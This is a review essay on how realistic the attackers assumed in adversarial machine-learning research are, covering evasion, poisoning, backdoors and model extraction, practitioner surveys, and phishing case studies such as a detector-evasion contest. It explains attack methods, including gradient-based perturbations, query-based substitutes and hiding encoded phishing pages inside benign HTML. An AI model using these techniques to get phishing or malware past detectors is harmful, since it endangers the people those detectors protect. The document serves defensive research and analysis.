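# How realistic are the attackers assumed in adversarial machine learning, and can their power be stated in money, time and effort?

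## How research describes what an attacker can do

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning models work, and of defences against them. A model is a program that a developer produces by fitting a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to example data. Spam filters, malware scanners and face-recognition services all contain such models, and some people would profit if those models gave wrong answers. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field's first papers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Interest grew sharply from 2014, after other researchers found that changes almost invisible to a person could make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025),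 reported more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

Researchers in this field have to specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. This specification is called the threat model.

### The four parts of a threat model

Researchers usually break a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. For example, suppose a spammer faces a simple filter that adds up a weight for each word in an email and blocks the email if the total is above 4. "Winner" has a weight of +3, "free" +2 and "meeting" −2. The spammer's message contains "winner" and "free", so it scores 5 and the filter blocks it.

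Her goal might be to get this message through while the filter keeps working normally for everybody else, which Biggio and Roli call an integrity violation. She might instead want to make the filter so unreliable that people switch it off (an availability violation), or to learn something confidential about the filter or its users (a privacy violation). Her goal also includes whether she wants to reach any inbox or only one particular person's.

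She may know any of these four things about the filter: the emails the developer trained it on, the features it looks at (here, words), the kind of algorithm, and the weights. With perfect knowledge she knows all four. Limited knowledge typically means that she knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the training emails or the weights. She can still collect her own spam and ordinary mail, train a substitute filter on it and practise on that. With zero knowledge she can only send emails and see what happens to them. Many papers call these levels white-box, grey-box and black-box. Biggio and Roli point out that her knowledge is never quite zero, since anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it sorts spam from legitimate mail and can guess roughly what kind of data the developer trained it on.

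The capability assumption is the part of the threat model that states what the attacker can alter or reach. NIST lists six capabilities: control over the training data, its labels, the inputs to the finished model, the model itself and its source code, and the ability to send queries and read the answers. The spammer controls the input because she writes the email. If she opens a mailbox with the same provider, she also has query access. She probably has no control over the source code. Her changes to the email are limited because it still has to sell something, just as disguised malware still has to run.

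Strategy is how she turns the other three into an attack. Biggio and Roli write it as an optimisation problem, which for a single email x comes to this:

maximise A(x′, θ) over all x′ in Φ(x)

Φ(x) is the set of altered emails she can send (her capability), θ is what she knows, and A measures how well an altered email x′ serves her goal. She picks the version she expects to work best, given what she knows. If she may add one word and knows the weights, she adds "meeting", the score falls from 5 to 3, and the email arrives. If she does not know the weights, she has to guess, as spammers did when they misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones.

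### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

What the spammer has just done is evasion: changing an input so that a deployed detector or classifier gets it wrong. Φ needs some limit, or she could replace her advertisement with a real meeting invitation and declare victory. In the toy case the limit might be a number of words. For images, researchers normally limit the distance between the original and the altered picture, and the commonest version of that limit is

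‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol δ stands for the change, a list with one entry for every colour value in the image. The double bars with the infinity sign mean "the size of the largest entry". The attacker may therefore alter every colour value in the image, but none by more than ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 comparison of attacks and defences, calls ε the perturbation budget.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale. The attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. The attacker also has perfect knowledge of the model. The score, called robust accuracy, is the share of images that the model would still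 classify correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute that exactly for a large network, so the benchmark runs several strong attacks and reports the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after all of them, which can only overstate the true figure.

Other distance measures allow the attacker different changes, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes two of them. The L0 distance counts how many pixels changed, regardless of by how much. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which stays small if many pixels change a little. The same CIFAR-10 benchmark has a second leaderboard with an L2 limit of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and moving all of them by the full 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times that limit. Whether a change is within the limit therefore depends on which distance measure the researchers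 chose. They set the limits so that the picture's correct label would stay the same, which has little to do with how hard an attacker must work.

Recent papers still use these units. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the leaderboard started by Croce and colleagues the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, and *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) limits its attacker to an average change of 4/255 per colour value, with a separate cap on the change to each value. Testing at a single ε shows only how a model performs at that limit. Biggio and Roli recommend raising the limit step by step and plotting accuracy against it, since a model that looks better than another at a small limit can look worse at a larger one.

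Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker places harmful examples in the data used to train the model. Spam filters are an obvious target because many of them keep learning from incoming mail. NIST describes work from 2008 in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on those messages began to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and block genuine mail. NIST also records large-scale attempts, around 2016, to retrain Gmail's filter by sending it millions of emails. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning that trains the model to make a chosen mistake only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

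Papers on poisoning usually describe an attacker's power as the percentage of the training data they can alter. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, take counts from an earlier survey, mostly of work on images. In 13 of the survey's 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data, and in the other three more than 30 percent. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent, and in the other 12 less than 10 percent. If a company trains an email filter on a million messages, an attacker would have to alter 100,000 of them to reach 10 percent.

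In model extraction the attacker wants the model itself. She sends it inputs and uses the answers either to work out its parameters or to train a copy that behaves the same way. If the toy filter returned its score as well as its verdict, an email containing only the word "free" would score 2, which is the weight of "free". One query per word would recover the whole filter, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take 10,000 queries. Neural networks are far harder to recover, and NIST notes that attackers mostly aim for a model that performs about as well, because exact recovery is generally infeasible. Extraction is often a step towards another attack. Once the spammer has a good copy of the filter, she can use it to prepare her evasion.

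Researchers measure the budget for a model extraction attack in queries. Of 40 extraction papers in a survey that Grosse and colleagues use, five needed fewer than 100 queries, nine needed between 100 and 1,000, sixteen needed between 1,000 and 100,000, and ten needed more than 100,000. Researchers also apply query budgets to evasion attacks when the attacker does not have the model's weights and has to learn by trial.

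All three limits (a distance, a percentage, a count) are abstract budgets: they restrict the attacker in mathematical units.

### Gradients, and why they need the weights

Many attacks in this literature rely on a gradient. For a given input, the gradient is a list of the rates at which the model's output changes when only one part of the input changes slightly, with one rate for each part. In the toy filter, the gradient is the list of weights. For example, one more "meeting" lowers the score by 2 whatever else the email contains.

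In a neural network the effect of one pixel depends on all the other pixels, so the attacker has to compute the gradient afresh for each image. She does this by running the image through the network and then working backwards from the output, layer by layer, multiplying by the weights of each layer as she goes. Without the weights there is nothing to multiply by. A classic attack, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write out in one line, makes the dependence visible:

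x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, a number that depends on the model's weights θ and is large when the model's answer is far from the correct label y. The symbol ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the image x, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry, up or down. So the attack moves each colour value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, using the full perturbation budget in one step. A stronger version takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

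An attacker without the weights can approximate a gradient from queries by changing each colour value slightly in turn and recording how the model's confidence changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 3,073 queries, one for the original and one for each of 3,072 altered copies, and gives the gradient at only a single point. More efficient search methods exist, and NIST reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for a complete evasion. Some work even when the model returns only a label and no confidence score. The attacker can also use the substitute model from the limited-knowledge case. She has its weights because she trained it, so she can compute gradients on it to craft an input, which often fools the target too. Researchers used such a substitute to evade the email protection system of Proofpoint, a security company.

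### The model and the system around it

A spammer faces a whole ML system, which includes preprocessing, hand-written rules, rate limits and human reviewers as well as the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) stress that most of the standard vocabulary describes only the model. An input may not even reach the model. In network intrusion detection, for example, traffic that matches a known attack signature commonly goes down a separate path with no machine learning in it. The paper also describes "invisible" systems, whose output ordinary users do not see. A spammer on a social network may notice some days later that her posts get no clicks, but she cannot tell which component acted or when. A threat model that grants her an immediate answer to every query does not fit her situation.

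The surrounding system can also make an attack easier. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached pictures, where filters that read words could not detect it. Counting altered words would not have captured this change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. It reports that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have removed them. Yet the team seldom saw an attack succeed on its first try, even when the attacker knew every component and all the weights. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs can therefore make attacks considerably harder even for a well-informed attacker.

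### Equal budgets, unequal effort

Two attackers with the same poisoning rate, the share of training data they can alter, can need very different access and effort. Suppose a company trains an image model on a million captioned pictures, and each attacker may alter 0.01 percent of them, or 100 pictures. One has to change the finished dataset on the company's server. That takes a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, enough familiarity with the company's storage to find the right files, and a willingness to risk prosecution. The other knows that the company gathers its pictures from a public website that anyone can edit. She opens an account and changes 100 entries before the company next downloads them. Grosse and colleagues' questions to practitioners also distinguish access to the final training data from tampering at its public source.

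Perturbation budgets also fail to measure how much effort an attack takes. An attacker who uploads an image file to a cloud service can set each colour value exactly, while one who wants to fool a camera in the street has to print an object or project light onto a surface. Evtimov and colleagues observe that the physical attack takes far more effort, equipment or expertise. They use an older term from computer security, "work factor", for the effort and resources an attack requires. A limit stated in money, time, labour or equipment is a cost budget.

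A threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) warns that this attacker may bear no relation to real ones. Researchers sometimes intend this, because they want to test a defence against the worst case. It remains an open question whether the powers researchers assume are realistic, and whether money, time and expertise would describe those powers better than distances, percentages and query counts do.

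## What research papers assume and what practitioners report

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed well over fifty papers that proposed defences against evasion, and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may alter it by no more than ε, a limit meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. Many of the papers gave security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey those rules.

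### Attackers and their easier options

The attackers they did find had other limits. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that looks for copies, but her viewers are on her side and will put up with a cropped picture or an odd border. A spammer or malware author can write anything that still does its job. Someone banned from a venue has to get past both its face-recognition cameras and its guards, but can wear any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face. Nobody is watching a thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face. A subtle change might help some of these people stay unnoticed for longer, but if it fails, they can try an obvious one.

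Papers on small changes often mentioned a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making such a sign takes expertise, and it may not fool a given car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind also knocks them down. In other examples from the literature, the attacker also has a better option. If a driver makes a traffic camera misread her number plate, her photograph goes to a human reviewer, so covering the plate with mud would work better. An impostor at a guarded checkpoint would do better with a good prosthetic mask, which fools both the guard and the camera, than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

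An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. If a model gets 5 percent of ordinary images wrong, she can submit ordinary images until it misclassifies one, which takes 20 tries on average. Many defences against small changes made models less accurate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about how much this matters. He argues in the paper that an attacker cares less about how many errors a model makes than about whether she can find one easily, repeat it, and use it on other models.

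The paper's five authors argue from examples, which they call sketches, and their failure to think of a case does not prove that none exists. They also exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which started from real attacks.

### What 88 papers assumed

To see whether later research was any closer to practice, Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. In 89 percent of the papers, the researchers tested only deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. Companies also use simpler models such as decision trees, some of which have no gradient to compute. Researchers tested on images in 63 percent of the papers, while only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20 percent included an experiment on a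 real system, and none of those systems was "invisible", meaning that the attacker cannot see its output.

Researchers did not mention cost in 27 percent of the papers. In another 57 percent, they tried to measure it in some way, usually in queries or lost performance, but often left out the time and expertise of the people involved. A few researchers gave prices. One team attacked object detectors with projectors, some of which cost a few hundred dollars, and two others calculated that the queries for their attacks would cost a few dollars.

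Between 2019 and 2021, the share of papers that used images fell from over 75 percent to about 50 percent, and the share that measured cost in some way rose from under 30 percent to over 60. The review leaves out the machine-learning conferences, so its percentages do not describe the whole field. They also don't measure how many researchers give their attackers access to gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what each paper's weakest attacker knew, but chose not to total the results because every paper described a different situation, often unclearly.

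Part of the trouble was inconsistent vocabulary. Co and colleagues, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. Shan and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who has the model but not the training data. Hui and colleagues call almost exactly that attacker "grey-box".

Researchers also use "black-box" to mean different things. Co and colleagues mean an attacker who knows nothing about the model and has no similar data to practise on. Suya and colleagues give their "black-box" attacker existing models that do the same job as the target, so she can practise on those before sending a single query. They also write, in one sentence, that she has no access to the target model and that she has access to it through its interface. A 50% success rate would therefore mean quite different things for the two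 teams' attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing the box labels with a statement of whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.

### What outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues put the question to 271 practitioners who build these systems, using an anonymous 43-question questionnaire that ran from April to July 2023. Seventy of them answered only part of it. The team recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups, did not pay participants, and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. About half the respondents had models in production, and roughly three quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America. Respondents with several projects picked one and reported what a third party could access.

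The team matched the answers to the six attacks that researchers study most. Two of these concern privacy. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, and attribute inference means working out a sensitive property of that data from the model's weights. The table gives evasion two rows because access to the weights makes such a difference. All percentages are of all 271 respondents, including those who skipped the question.

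| Attack | What a third party has to reach | Respondents reporting that access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Final training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Final training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with the weights | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the weights | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
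| Attribute inference | The weights | 4.8% |

Each of the six attacks was therefore possible on at least one project. Outsiders could submit inputs on about one project in three, but could get the weights on only about one in 25. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice.

The 6.6 percent figure for poisoning excludes tampering at a public source. Among respondents who kept their final data closed, 47.1 percent took none of it from public sources, about 32 percent took up to three quarters, and 10 percent took more. The team estimates that about 11 percent of all respondents took 10 to 30 percent of their data from public sources. Most poisoning papers assume the attacker can alter that much of the training data. Even this comparison overstates the attacker's power, since someone who can edit one website cannot alter everything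 a company downloads.

Most of the extraction papers in the team's count needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only about 12 percent of respondents set a limit in that range, but this figure understates how many systems the attacks could work on, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 29 percent of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, and more than half of those set no limit. The more serious problem is that 36.5 percent allowed outsiders no queries at all and another 15.5 percent allowed fewer than 100.

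These figures may understate what attackers can reach. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners can report only the routes they know about. The questionnaire counted clients as part of the company, not as third parties, so the table may leave out access that an attacker could get by becoming a customer. The figures also weight every project equally, so a small firm's internal forecasting tool counts as much as a bank's fraud detector, which far more people have a reason to attack.

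### When a robust model is worth its cost

Even where an attack is possible, preventing it may cost more than putting up with it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that training a model to withstand attacks can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and that the resulting "robust" model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

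Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attackers' inputs wrong only as often as any others. Both assumptions favour the robust model. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If every error costs the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

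z = pA

With an accuracy of 95 percent and one input in 100 coming from an attacker, the robust model can afford to lose 0.95 of a percentage point. Successful attacks often cost more than honest mistakes, of course, because a fraudster does not give the money back. If each one costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

z(1 − p) = c · p(A − z)

Suppose the robust model scores 5 points lower. It is then worth using only if c is at least 5.5 when one input in 100 comes from an attacker, or at least about 56 when one in 1,000 does.

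Goodfellow gives a numerical example of the same trade-off in his dissent. He and two colleagues compared an undefended image model with one trained using a particular defence. The defended model was the better choice only if the kind of attacker it was trained to resist was present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

All of this depends on p, which hardly anyone knows. Raff and colleagues estimate it partly by judgement. They put it near zero for all poisoning attacks and for any other attack that needs perfect knowledge, but call evasion with limited or zero knowledge realistic. To support these ratings, they review eight published cases and report finding no poisoning case in which the attacker had less than perfect knowledge. But they had first excluded manual attacks, including the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. NIST also describes attempts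 to retrain Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, which look like the kind of attack Raff and colleagues rate as unrealistic. Their estimate for poisoning is therefore probably too low.

Raff and colleagues are more persuasive when they suggest alternatives to making a model robust. Criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. For such cases, they propose registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. Raff and colleagues are less convincing about an attack that copied a commercial translation model for one language pair. They argue that a thief would have to repeat it some 5,000 times to cover every pair the product supports, and might as well build her own model, but this holds only if she wants every pair.

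They do recommend robust models for governments, banks, and suppliers whose models end up inside other companies' products. They also expect that as a company closes its ordinary security holes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### The case for assuming a strong attacker

Researchers who assume perfect knowledge can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that a company cannot rely on the attacker's ignorance. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. In two of Raff and colleagues' own cases, outsiders could find out how a system worked. In one, a misconfigured web service let anyone obtain a facial-recognition company's training data and code. In the other, researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance, which anyone could install at home,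 and found the list it used to recognise harmless programs. They then added text from that list to malware, which got past the product.

Almost half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents start from somebody else's model and train it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it too, and so may not need a leak.

It is less clear how much an attacker's ignorance of a model protects it in practice. Raff and colleagues cite a test in which evasion succeeded 100 percent of the time when the attacker had perfect knowledge, and at most 33 percent of the time when the knowledge was imperfect. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work that found a much smaller gap than earlier estimates, but that work studied membership inference, not evasion. Raff and colleagues also note that an intruder who has stolen the model has already broken into the company and may have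 easier ways to do damage.

An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper considered it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but not to rely on one that works only because the attacker does not know what it is. A limit of 100 queries a day still restricts an attacker who has read about it, while a secret trick for cleaning up images may become worthless once the attacker learns of it. The possibility of leaks is therefore a good reason to test a defence against someone who knows all about it, but it is not evidence of how likely a company is to face such an attacker.

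Supporters of worst-case testing can also argue that a defence which survives the strongest attacker will survive weaker ones. This is mathematically sound if the strong attacker knows everything the weak one knows and can make every change the weak one can. She can then copy any of the weak one's attacks, so the model cannot do better against her. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and use it to check published results. When researchers report that their model holds up better against a stronger attacker, they have probably run the stronger attack badly.

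Real attackers usually know less than the attacker in a paper, but they can change the input far more. Gilmer and colleagues showed why this matters, using a defence that Mądry and colleagues built for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break it while changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit alone and changed the background as much as they liked. A person could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the model's weights, architecture or training data, and half the time they needed six queries or fewer to produce an error. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything about the model but can only change each pixel slightly may therefore fail against one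 who knows nothing about it but can make larger changes.

The best argument for assuming strong attackers is that they help researchers measure robustness. When a model withstands a weak attack, you can't tell from the result alone whether the model is robust or the attack is poor. Stronger attacks can expose weaknesses that researchers would not have found by waiting for criminals to attack. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later researchers, using better attacks, found to be less robust than first reported.

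A public argument on Twitter in July 2022, reprinted by Apruzzese and colleagues, shows how a measurement of a model's weakness can be confused with the risk of a real attack. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that engineering a tool to produce varied malware without leaving a recognisable pattern takes more work than calculating an evasive change. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, whose research includes attacks of this kind, answered that he and his colleagues wanted to show that detectors using deep learning on a program's raw bytes were much less secure than other kinds. They had never set out to beat a complete antivirus product.

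Biggio and Berlin can both be right. Biggio was comparing designs, so it made sense to give every design the same strong opponent. Berlin was deciding what to protect first, so he also needed to know how often anyone would try the attack, how much damage they would do, and whether they had an easier route. Phishers, for instance, often need only blur or crop a company's logo. Robust accuracy measures none of these three things. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise consider perfect-knowledge attackers appropriate in research, and think it reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first.

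Testing against a strong attacker is only as useful as the task that attacker is given. Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed small changes to inputs as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that whatever solved it would also solve harder problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this had not happened, because the best defences had trained directly on the score. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in the revised version of their paper, ask for benchmarks with threat models closer to real use, and want researchers to keep laboratory benchmarks as a separate line of work.

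## Phishing and spam: what observed attackers do and what it costs them

Spam and phishing are good places to look for real attackers, because the companies that filter them deal with new attempts every day. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or card details, usually through an imitation of a company's login page. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, reviews 88 research papers and describes three cases from practice: Facebook's defences against spam, a month of pages from a commercial phishing detector, and a contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors. Four of the paper's six authors worked in industry.

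### Facebook's four layers

A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture on Facebook with a link to her website has to get past four layers of defense, the last of which is the models that judge content. In most research papers on this problem, she would only have to alter the picture until a single model accepted it.

The automation layer checks for signs that a script, bot, browser extension or other program is acting instead of a person. This hinders attacks that rely on repeated queries. An attack that needs 500 queries is efficient by research standards, but on Facebook it means uploading 500 versions of nearly the same picture, which hardly anyone would do by hand. If a script uploads them over a short period, Facebook can block it before any model analyses the picture.

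Posting also requires an account, and the access layer checks whether the spammer obtained hers legitimately, because most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The activity layer then compares her behaviour with that of ordinary users: whom she contacts, what mix of actions she takes and how fast. Only the application layer judges the content itself, and the nudity and hate-speech models that researchers like to attack are most useful to Facebook there. Most offenders who reach this layer are real users breaking the rules on a small scale.

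Since the system is "invisible", a spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell whether to alter the picture, find a better account or post more slowly. The layers also share information. If the fake-account detector flags her as suspicious but with too little confidence to block her, Facebook may lower the number of posts she can make. A separate stage then decides on the response, which might be a ban, a removed post, a test that she is human, or nothing yet. She may even get different responses to the same picture at different times. If she is working by trial and error, a response that changes for an unrelated reason can mislead her.

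One of the paper's anonymous reviewers objected that millions of people upload pictures every day, so a careful spammer might look just like them. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that such a spammer would be harder to detect, but doubt that she would make any money. Hardly anyone who sees an advertisement for fake sunglasses buys a pair, so spammers have to post in bulk. If an average post earned a tenth of a cent, a spammer who imitated a normal user by posting ten times a day would make one cent a day. Facebook can tolerate missing the few who do this. This argument applies only to attackers who earn little from each post. Somebody who wants to reach one particular victim may be willing to spend days on a single message.

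David Freeman, who co-wrote the paper, worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, so the description comes partly from the company itself. It is good evidence of how the system works, but it includes no figures for how many attacks each layer stops or how much spammers spend to get through.

### A hundred phishing pages

To see whether criminals were using the attacks researchers study, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts could mean that such attacks are rare, or that companies do not notice or report them.

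They then turned to a security company that sells a phishing detector. The detector combines several image models for tasks such as recognising logos, comparing a page's appearance with known pages and finding login forms. When the combined score is inconclusive, the page goes to a human analyst. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 of those connected with the 40 most imitated websites went to analysts.

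Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the detector. Most of the other pages had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo or a changing background like the one on Netflix's site. The table shows the tactics they found on the 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic.

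| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking part of the page | 3 |

Many of these tactics stop software from reading text in an image. If the detector can't read the company's name, it has more trouble working out which company the page imitates. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and anyone with an image editor can blur a logo. Apruzzese and colleagues call the tactics "cheap", but that is their judgement, since nobody timed the people who made these pages. Still, cropping a picture seems unlikely to take much time or money. The tactics may also backfire, because a missing logo or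 a misspelled "password" could make some victims suspicious.

A phisher who wanted to calculate what to change on her page would struggle to get feedback from the detector. She would have to subscribe to the product, open the page herself and wait to see whether the company added it to its blocklist.

The sample is small, comes from one company in one month, and contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. Any page that it confidently classified as legitimate would have passed without reaching an analyst, so the most successful evasions are missing, whatever method they used. Pages that the detector confidently blocked are missing too, and without them nobody can calculate how often the tactics work. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible.

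Without asking the attacker, no one can prove from a finished phishing page that she did not use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admit this, and they add on a poster about the paper that real attackers may compute gradients, though no one can prove it yet. The 100 pages are good evidence that simple tactics can confuse a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that criminals use nothing else.

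Phishers can also try to keep their pages away from detectors. Abnormal AI's *Flask Phishing Kit* describes phishing software that turns away known security scanners and prompts visitors for a verification code. It then shows each victim a login page with their own organisation's logo, so the phisher does not have to distort the logo to avoid detection. None of these steps requires the phisher to know anything about the detection model. However, the report covers only one kit, and Abnormal AI sells email security.

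### What 320 queries cost

In the third case, the organisers recorded how many queries each attacker used. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a 42-day contest that began on 6 August 2021. Contestants had to rewrite the HTML of ten artificial phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, while keeping each page's screenshot exactly the same. A page passed a detector if it received a phishing probability below 0.1, and each pass earned one point, for a maximum of 70. Ties went to the team that used fewer queries. Testing all ten pages on all seven detectors took 70 queries.

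Nine teams entered and four got full marks. The dates below come from Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained the organisers' log of submissions.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Making many queries was not enough to score well. The team in last place used 110,222 queries and scored 3 points, while another team scored 36 points with 129.

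Ryan Reeves, who worked alone and came third, tried pages from a list of popular websites until he found one that all seven detectors accepted, Adobe's home page. He hid the phishing page inside it as a block of encoded text and added a short script that decoded the text and displayed the phishing page when a browser opened the file.

The winners were two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky. They considered querying the detectors to build copies they could practise on, but the leader had already reached 70 points with 343 queries, and copying would have taken too many. They relied instead on their knowledge of phishing and, in their words, "pure chance". Because the detectors answered so quickly, the pair guessed that the software read the raw HTML without displaying the page. The last three detectors often gave identical scores, so the pair saved queries by testing new ideas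 on the detector before those three. After several failures, they suspected that the detectors were reacting to an unusual mix of characters, so they scattered the encoded phishing page among verses from the Bible. Nine of the ten pages passed. The tenth was too large, and they had to find a more compact encoding in the last hours of the contest. In another version of the account, Kaspersky notes that the pair used no adversarial machine-learning techniques as such.

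The Kaspersky pair used 47 percent fewer queries than Reeves, but the two of them finished on day 42, while Reeves finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues report this as an eightfold increase in absolute time, but multiplying people by days gives 84 person-days against 12, which is seven times as much, and the ratio in calendar time is only 3.5.

Even the ratio of seven does not measure work, because it assumes that everyone worked every day from the start of the contest. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves report that the winners took a "wait-and-see" approach, holding back to see how others did. If you count only the days from each team's first submission to its last, the totals are 24 and 8 person-days, and the ratio falls to three. Kaspersky's own accounts do not mention a deliberate wait, and one of them implies that the pair noticed the score of 343, which only appeared on day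 41, as they started work. If that is literally true, they did nearly everything in about a day and perhaps worked less than Reeves. Apruzzese and colleagues find that hard to believe, because the pair had made a submission on day 31 and submitted nine working pages only seven hours after the score of 343 appeared.

In an appendix, Apruzzese and colleagues discuss how much human effort each team put in, but they offer an interpretation, not an estimate in hours. The scores were public, so the second-placed team knew it had to beat Reeves's 608 queries, and Kaspersky knew it had to beat the second-placed team's 343. Without Reeves, they argue, the others would probably have used more queries. They also suspect that copying the detectors would have taken more queries but less human effort. They think the fourth-placed team automated most of its 9,982 queries, which is plausible, but the team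 did not publish its method.

CUJO AI, which supplied the detectors, gives the only figures for both queries and labour. Its own testers needed about 5,000 queries and a few days of intense effort to get the maximum score, although they knew something about how the detectors worked. A few days is more believable for an attack like this than 84 person-days, though CUJO AI does not say how many people were involved.

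The contest rules also gave entrants a reason to spend labour on saving queries, and a criminal may not have that reason. Suppose the Kaspersky pair each spent just one extra day working out how to use fewer queries than Reeves, and a day of their time was worth $200. They would have spent $400 worth of labour to save 288 queries, or about $1.40 per query. That makes sense if it wins a contest or if every query risks exposure, but not if queries are nearly free.

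Most of the effort went into getting the attack to work the first time, which is its development cost. The marginal cost, that of repeating the attack once, was probably much lower. It was not quite zero, as the Kaspersky pair found with their tenth page. CUJO AI expected a low marginal cost when it designed the contest. It thought a trick would tend to work on all the pages or none, so it varied the difficulty of the detectors rather than the pages. The detectors were all versions of one model, with tighter limits on more and more of the inputs that contestants could manipulate.

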